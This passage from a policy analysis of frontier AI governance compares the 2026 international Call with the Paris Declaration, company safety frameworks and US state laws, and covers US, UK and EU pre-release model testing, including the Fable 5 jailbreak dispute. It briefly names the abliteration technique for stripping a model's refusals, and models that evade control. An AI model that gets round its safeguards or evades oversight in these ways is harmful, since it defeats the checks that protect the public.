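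3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request is the most ambitious, even though its verb is only "explore". No international body can currently do any of those things for frontier models. Verification would also fill a gap in the Hiroshima reports and the Seoul commitments, under which nobody checks companies' claims.

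The Call stayed open for endorsement, so the number of signatories depends on the date. At launch, the official count was 22 leaders from 20 countries, with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen among the 22, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, it was 21 countries plus the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 25 September, it was 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

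The United States and China were not among the 26. As of 22 September, Stanciuc also listed the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

Critics in Norway attacked the Call within a week. Professor Morten Goodwin told the public broadcaster that the Call had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*), and other experts called it toothless.

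They have a case, and the wording strengthens it. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and no signatory promised to pass a law. Most leading frontier developers are American or Chinese, so signing placed very little burden on most of these governments. The duties they asked for would fall mainly on firms based elsewhere. The EU is a partial exception because it already has a law it can use against foreign companies that sell there.

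### The Paris Declaration

The second text came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. About 50 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, took part, many of them by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French government calls the text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a title that is easy to confuse with the September appeal. The Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), and this section describes the Dutch version.

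The developers promise to support evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outsiders little access today could read the second condition as permission to keep access limited. The developers also commit, without a qualifier, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

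The sentence just before it is stronger. It commits all the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment covers the model's whole life cycle and sounds close to what the September leaders wanted, but it is only as demanding as the national standards. In a country that has set or recognised none, a developer has nothing to comply with.

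The Declaration's signatories plan to build a common framework for evaluation and risk management, publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and set up a public repository for them. They also point to an existing network of government evaluators that can help make results comparable. They recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Declaration does not mention an international institution of the kind the Call proposed, and it has no capability thresholds. It lists "verification" among the areas where the participants want quick results, but makes no commitment on it. The word is missing from the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which may be a slightly earlier draft.

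Some of the Declaration's contents go beyond the Call. The most concrete is a commitment by developers to have fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down a model, including during training and internal use. This covers the period before release, which the Council of Europe's Convention mostly leaves out. The commitment applies only to operations "within their control", so it does not cover copies of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that other people are running. An outsider could in principle check such a mechanism by asking for a demonstration, but the Declaration gives nobody the right to request one.

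The developers also address the removal of safeguards, including "abliteration", a technique for editing an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of dealing with it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models, but they do not commit to any specific action.

To protect whistleblowers, governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The developers recognise that their internal governance must include reporting lines that protect researchers. Governments also recognise a need to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, a subject the Call does not mention.

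The strength of each item depends largely on its verb. Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, "acknowledge" the problem of stripped safeguards, and "recognize" the need for good internal governance. A company could later be accused of breaking only the items it "commits" to.

### Who signed which text

The table compares the Call's list at launch with the Paris list that the Dutch government published on 10 November. Both texts stayed open to new signatories, and at least six more countries joined the Call in its first four days.

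| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Governments on both lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| On the Call's launch list only (21 September 2026) | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
| On the Paris list only (9 November 2026) | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
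| Companies on the Paris list | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The Paris list changed within a day or so. The Prime Minister of Canada at first named six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom. The Canadian list also had a tenth company, the Japanese firm Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. It included four civil society bodies, among them LawZero, the safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio.

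The United States and China signed neither text, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions. Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta also did not sign. Amazon and xAI are not on either version of the company list.

Fifteen of the Call's 20 original countries are missing from the Paris list, including Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. This is probably due more to who attended than to what each government thinks of the text. Macron invited leaders, executives and researchers, while the Nordic leaders had gathered support from governments across several regions. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris declaration. What these three countries want from a common standard is a separate question from how strict the tests should be.

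### Dilution, or the price of company signatures

On testing alone, the Paris text looks like a weaker version of the Call. In September, leaders wanted mandatory testing with sufficient access for evaluators, but by November developers were offering to support evaluation where appropriate. The French safety group CeSIA thought the result was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits.

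"Dilution" describes the Council of Europe's Convention, where negotiators weakened particular clauses of a single text, but it fits the Call and the Declaration less well. Those two have different authors, and the Declaration cites the Call as part of its groundwork without replacing it. Five governments signed both. The two texts also have different purposes. The September leaders were telling companies what to do, while in Paris nine or ten companies made promises of their own. Even a weak promise by a company can be worth more than a strong demand from a government that does not regulate it.

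The qualifiers may have been added to get companies to sign, but they seem to concede more than some signatories needed. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had already signed the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires outside evaluation with two exceptions. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that major American developers had also agreed, in a separate White House accord, to set up partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December. The most important companies in Paris had therefore accepted more elsewhere than the Declaration asked of them. They might have resisted making the same promise worldwide, since the Code concerns only models sold in the EU, but it is not obvious that they needed the word "appropriate" twice in one sentence.

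Other signatories had better reasons to want flexibility. Synthesia makes AI video and Black Forest Labs makes image models, and testing either company's products for help with biological weapons would achieve little. A duty that is "proportionate to the risk" makes sense for a group this mixed. But a minimum standard could instead define which developers it covers, as the EU and California do, and then state the duty without qualifiers. The Paris text refers to "developers of frontier models" without defining them, so it needs the qualifiers to limit the duty for lower-risk developers.

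The softer wording also failed to bring in the most important signatories. The Convention's concessions on private companies at least coincided with an American signature, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris text, which would have required little of them. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with how strict it was. Adding "where appropriate" will not persuade a government that objects to international oversight in principle, and in that case the governments that wanted stricter duties have given them up without gaining its signature.

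An even softer text followed on 4 December, when the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles III had hosted in Scotland. The foundation does not intend them to prescribe regulation. It describes companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors, whereas LaCasse reports that developers signed the principles. Stanciuc and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) report that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

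## Published safety frameworks and model reports

No candidate duty has wider support than the duty to write and publish a safety framework. CSIS found it in all nine of the texts it compared, and the Seoul signatories promised a framework by a fixed date. Several other duties depend on it. An auditor needs a written commitment to audit against, and a regulator can hardly question a company's decision to release a model if the company never stated what would have led it to withhold the model.

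Companies began writing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have similar parts. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, shows how the parts fit together.

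A safety framework starts with a list of dangers. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the research that produces its successors. For each danger, the company writes a threat model describing a plausible path from a model's abilities to severe harm. Other companies' frameworks most often cover similar dangers, but their lists vary. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

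Capability thresholds are the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

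OpenAI measures this help against the tools that were available in 2021, before modern chatbots. If it compared each model with the best tools of the day, every new model would add only a little to the one before, and a series of small steps could take the industry well past the danger level without any single model crossing it. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by comparing its models with a world without generative AI. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that merely matched a rival's dangerous abilities might not count.

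The company then tests the model. If the testers use poor prompts or give the model too few tools, it can do badly and look safer than it is. Good frameworks therefore commit testers to elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything the model can do.

The test results determine which safeguards OpenAI must have. If a new model gives novices real help with a known biological threat, well beyond what they could have had in 2021, it has reached High. OpenAI may keep developing it with security controls in place, but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the model can also run the laboratory equipment and do the whole job alone, it has reached Critical, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In both cases, OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

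All twelve frameworks in METR's survey also have some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

Companies use the same risk labels to mean different things. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI might rate the same model only High, because its Critical level requires either a new threat or a model that can act without human involvement. An international standard that told every developer to "apply strong safeguards at the critical level" would therefore take effect at different capability levels for different firms.

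### How the framework became a legal duty

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states. The legislature's stated reason for the law was that, although the major developers already published frameworks as a best practice, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

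Under the text of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten topics. Most of them could have come from the company frameworks:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
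5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing risks from in-house use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The statute does not prescribe an answer to any of the ten. For example, a developer has to describe its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes.

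The framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", which California's SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general kind, so a developer can't dismiss a danger because a rival's chatbot already gives the same instructions.

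New York adopted nearly the same text after rewriting its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (previously $30 million), according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

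Two of the remaining differences between the rewritten act and California's affect the framework. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics. It also allows a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules, including on what else developers must report or publish. New York could therefore tighten some requirements without passing another law, which California's statute does not provide for.

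Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same ten topics but delays the framework until 2028, when annual outside audits also begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers sell the same models across the country.

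The table compares these laws with the safety chapter of the EU Code. "The public" and "the regulator" apply to the framework, not to reports on particular models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| What the public gets | The framework, with redactions | The framework, with redactions | The framework, with redactions | A summary, where necessary |
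| What the regulator gets | The public version | The public version, unless new rules require more | The public version | The full text |
| Deadline for sharing changes | 30 days, with reasons | 30 days, with reasons | 30 days, with reasons | Five business days, to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the AI Act |

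All three states allow the same redactions. A developer may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But none of the three statutes requires it to routinely send that version to the state.

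The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to have a "state-of-the-art" framework ready at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. For the main listed risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a model could pass the top tier and leave the company with no further point at which to stop. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations in other countries.

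### Having, publishing and following a framework

Writing a safety framework, publishing it and following it are separate duties, and a company can meet one while failing another. SB 53 imposes all three duties in a single sentence, but showing compliance with each takes a different kind of evidence.

Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a framework. If the company doesn't have to publish, it is harder to tell whether it has one at all. In Europe, the AI Office can tell because signatories must send it their frameworks.

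Following the framework is the hardest duty to check, because most of the evidence is inside the company. An outsider can read a developer's promise to test every model for biological risk but can't see how carefully it ran the tests. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. The attorney general can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about compliance, unless the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Under the EU Code, a company with a model on the market must assess its own adherence at least once a year and record any lapses and the reasons for them. That record would be useful to a regulator, though the company has an incentive to report few lapses.

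Penalties for breaking a framework also encourage companies to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model before release, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If neither arranges a test, only the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a fine. The first company's lawyers will probably advise it to copy the second's wording.

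A developer can also change its published framework. SB 53 allows it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. As written, the law would let a company drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The company could not hide everything, because it must publish a report on the model by the day of release. But the statute has no test for whether the justification is adequate.

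### Reports on individual models

A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a model report covers one. Developers usually call these reports system cards or model cards and publish them at launch. The equivalent under SB 53 is a transparency report, which a developer may include in a system card.

For each new model, every frontier developer in California must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A smaller developer can therefore comply without publishing any test results, even if its model is very capable.

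New York and Illinois use the same two lists. Illinois also calls for the summaries to be machine-readable, to make the developers' claims easier to verify.

A developer does not have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to others. If it keeps the model for its own staff, it must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The public may therefore know least about a laboratory's newest models while only the laboratory is using them.

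The EU has two kinds of report, and neither goes mainly to the public. The first covers general-purpose models of all sizes, except some open-source ones. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a company fills in a documentation form or records the same information in another way, and keeps each version for ten years. The AI Office can request this information. Firms that build products on the model receive the parts intended for them, and can ask for more if they need it to understand the model or comply with the law. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of the information.

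The second, the Safety and Security Model Report, applies to models with systemic risk. It requires much more than a California transparency report. The company has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A regulator can use the samples to check whether a model failed a biology test because it lacked the ability or because a question was badly written. The company also has to describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

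The company should send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish. The public gets a summary only "as necessary", according to LexBlog.

In California, the public sees the same report as the state, but that report can lack detail. In Europe, the regulator receives a great deal of information, but everyone else has to trust the regulator to read it closely. An international minimum standard could require both a public summary and a full confidential report. Most leading Western developers already produce both.

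### Whether companies keep their commitments

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Ten of the original 16 companies appear in METR's list of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The six missing companies are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Only twelve companies in total had published frameworks, so at least eight of the current 20 signatories had not.

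This record is mixed, even though the promise required only a document. Some of the companies without a framework may not have considered their models frontier models, and Inflection had largely stopped competing at the frontier. But all of them had signed the same text, and nobody had the authority to demand the missing frameworks.

METR's survey also covers what the frameworks contain. Its staff looked for nine common elements in the published documents and quoted the passages where they found them.

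| Element | Frameworks that have it, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Oversight of the framework | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | None |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
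| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The elements that every company has are mostly easy to promise. The least common are a commitment to test properly and a point at which development stops, which are also the two most likely to delay a company or produce an unwelcome result.

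Cohere and Naver signed the Seoul commitments, which ask for thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, but METR found no capability thresholds in either company's framework. The two companies may have defined intolerable risk in some other way. By December 2025, eight of the 16 original signatories had a framework with capability thresholds.

METR's counts record whether a framework includes an element, not how strong that element is. For instance, xAI gets credit for capability thresholds, although its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The survey also doesn't test whether companies followed their frameworks. METR is not a detached observer, since it invented the concept and has reviewed some companies' risk reports, including Anthropic's in 2026.

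In a second study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. They found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most of the measures.

This finding weakens the complaint that the EU invented its requirements. It is much weaker evidence that companies were already complying, and Stelling and colleagues warn against reading it that way. A relevant quote can be a firm commitment or a passing remark, and five companies out of a dozen or more is a minority. The final Code also differs from the third draft. Knowing how many companies had done what each measure describes would be more informative, but public documents rarely show this.

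The evidence that companies weaken their own frameworks is less systematic. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball accuse all three leading developers (apparently Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, over the past two years. They list no individual cases and describe some of the conduct as alleged, so the charge is hard to assess.

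Readers can trace one change in METR's survey. OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Version 2 of its framework has only High and Critical levels, and High concerns help to novices. A model with the same abilities would now cross no threshold. If the medium level triggered no extra safeguards, the public lost only an early warning. OpenAI may have thought the simpler scale was clearer, but it did not need approval from anyone outside the company to make the change.

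Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 in METR's December 2025 survey, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. Frequent revision is not a bad sign in itself, and a company that learned more about its models without ever changing its framework would be more worrying. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company revised its framework because of better evidence or to allow a product release. The new laws help a little by requiring companies to give reasons for a change, and the EU Code requires a log of how and why each version differs from the last.

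### Who decides how good a framework must be

Haykel and Kimball mainly object that no law in force or proposed when they wrote requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Under SB 53, a large developer could comply by publishing a biological threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, and then following it. ARI argues that letting companies define safety on their own terms amounts to having no standards.

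The objection holds for the American statutes but is overstated if applied to Europe. The AI Act obliges providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework and a yearly assessment of its adequacy. The company makes that assessment itself, but the Commission can disagree and use its powers under the Act, whereas California's attorney general has no general power to reject a framework for being too weak.

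ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a way to close the gap in the United States. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for frameworks and revise them on a fixed schedule, drawing on company practice, government testing and independent research. Each framework would have to cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area the developer would explain its tests and why they suffice, define thresholds by model behaviour or test results, and say when it would notify the government. The regulator could adopt a stronger measure once a single developer had shown that it worked. It could relax a technical requirement as the science improved, but could not lower the margin of safety.

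ARI separates two questions that an examiner would ask: whether a company follows its framework, and whether the framework is good enough. An examiner can judge compliance against a fixed text, but whether the framework is good enough is a public policy decision that ARI would never let a private auditor make. The blueprint would apply to firms that train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Because it uses spending instead of revenue, it would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell.

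The usual reply is that nobody yet knows enough to write such standards. Microsoft says its framework uses qualitative thresholds because understanding of risk assessment is still "nascent and evolving". The EU Code similarly acknowledges that finding the most effective safety methods remains "an evolving challenge". If a regulator wrote a particular test into law, the test might be useless a year later, but companies would still have to run it. They might also put less effort into better methods that didn't count towards legal compliance.

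New York's original RAISE Act shows a practical difficulty with setting a standard of adequacy. It banned the release of models that carried too much risk but left developers to guess how much was too much, and the governor understandably complained that it was not specific enough. A more specific rule, however, would have needed settled science that critics say does not exist. Legislators replaced the ban with disclosure requirements, which leave open how much risk is too much.

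The EU's "state-of-the-art" wording is an attempt at a compromise. The requirement rises as methods improve, and a company may use a different method if it can show results at least as good. But the leading companies largely determine the state of the art, so if they all test badly, bad tests may become the benchmark. ARI tries to avoid this by letting the regulator go beyond industry practice. That requires a regulator with enough expertise to know better than the companies, and ARI accepts that the deepest technical knowledge is inside the laboratories.

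A related problem is that enforcing its rule against lowering the margin of safety would require the regulator to compare the safety of two sets of safeguards, perhaps for different kinds of model. If researchers can't yet measure that, the regulator would either block sensible changes or accept the developer's word that nothing had become less safe.

Scientific uncertainty is a better reason to leave the level of a threshold open than to require no threshold at all. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's survey already have capability thresholds, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. An international minimum standard could require both, along with a fixed baseline like OpenAI's 2021 tools, so that small advances would not add up unnoticed. It could also adopt the EU's rule that the scale must always include a level the model has not reached. Under such a standard,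 Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA would have had to add thresholds to the frameworks METR read, but most of the leading American companies would have had less to change. A developer could still set its thresholds too high. To prevent this, a government would need the power to reject a framework, and none of the three American states has explicitly given its regulator that power.

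## Government access to models before release

Pre-deployment access lets a government body examine a model before its public release and check part of what the developer says about it. A government that only reads the developer's safety framework has to rely on the developer's account. Requiring access by law has much less support than requiring safety frameworks. It is not among the four measures that CSIS found in all nine texts it examined, and the American and British governments get their access mostly by agreement with the companies.

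### What a government actually gets

The simplest form of access is an account on the developer's servers, where testers type questions and read the answers. The weights stay with the company, but the company also receives the questions, which could reveal what a government knows about building a weapon. A government can avoid this by running the model on its own classified computers, but that may create another copy of the weights that a spy could steal.

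A commercial model's safeguards will normally make it refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, so a tester learns only that it refuses. To find out whether the model could give a useful answer, the tester needs a version that doesn't refuse. A thorough government would test both versions, because criminals may find a way around the safeguards.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of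 national security specialists. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

NIST's announcement does not specify how many days CAISI has for testing or whether it ever receives the weights. It describes the benefits as better information for the government and "voluntary product improvements" by the company. CAISI can therefore warn a developer that a model is dangerous, but the announced terms give it no power to stop the release.

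### The American sequence of 2026

The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos on a restricted basis. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of an order that would allow such models to be released only after they had "been proven safe", as CSIS recounts. President Trump delayed the order because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Negotiators also cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026).

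On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary version. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful with biological weapons might not qualify. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. The order also states that nothing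 in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

The reasons only partly became public. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the commerce secretary's letter cited possible use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the treasury secretary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting around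 a model's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which Anthropic said other public models would do without any jailbreak.

This episode is awkward for supporters of pre-deployment access, because the government already had that access. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. After Anthropic released the model, the government objected to a much narrower technique.

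The testing may have been competent, but there was no agreement on how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the industry had no shared scale for rating severity, and that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun working on one. A minimum standard that gave governments access but did not define an unacceptable result could easily lead to the same dispute.

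On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the reported technique. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the US government on pre-release testing.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 partners that the government had approved. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the government had asked for the limited launch, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration approved customers case by case. The administration reportedly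 wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments or criminals could use the model. It cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on both left and right say the result amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together created such a system, though no single step did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order itself an involuntary preapproval regime, regardless of its text. One AI executive told Politico that it was a "European-style" licensing regime, although the EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

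A normal licensing law forbids an activity without permission, sets criteria for granting permission, and names an official who can refuse it. The American system has no published criteria, and no known rule makes it illegal to skip the voluntary framework. But the government has shown that it can cut off customers' access to a model, and two weeks after it did so, OpenAI agreed to a request to limit a launch. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had the government's treatment of Anthropic in mind. That seems likely, although OpenAI had been discussing its plans with the government anyway.

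The phrase "licensing without a statute" fits the GPT-5.6 request better than the Anthropic directive, which probably had a statutory basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for chip sales to particular buyers in China, but before the directive it had never used one to exclude all foreigners. Congress wrote the act to control exports, not to decide whether an AI model is safe to sell.

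*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary framework around the order's deadline of 1 August, then refused to disclose what was in it or who had seen it. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Other governments would struggle to adopt a framework they cannot read. Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

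### Britain and the EU

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It publishes some of its findings, including cyber tests of two OpenAI models (discussed further under capability red lines).

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to demand access to a model through the developer's interface or other technical means. It would mostly use this power to investigate models already on the market, and the power does not guarantee it time to test a model before release.

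The EU has also had to rely on goodwill. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The confirmation came nearly two months after the model's April launch and two months before the Commission's powers took effect in August.

| | CAISI agreements | US framework under the June order | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
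|---|---|---|---|---|
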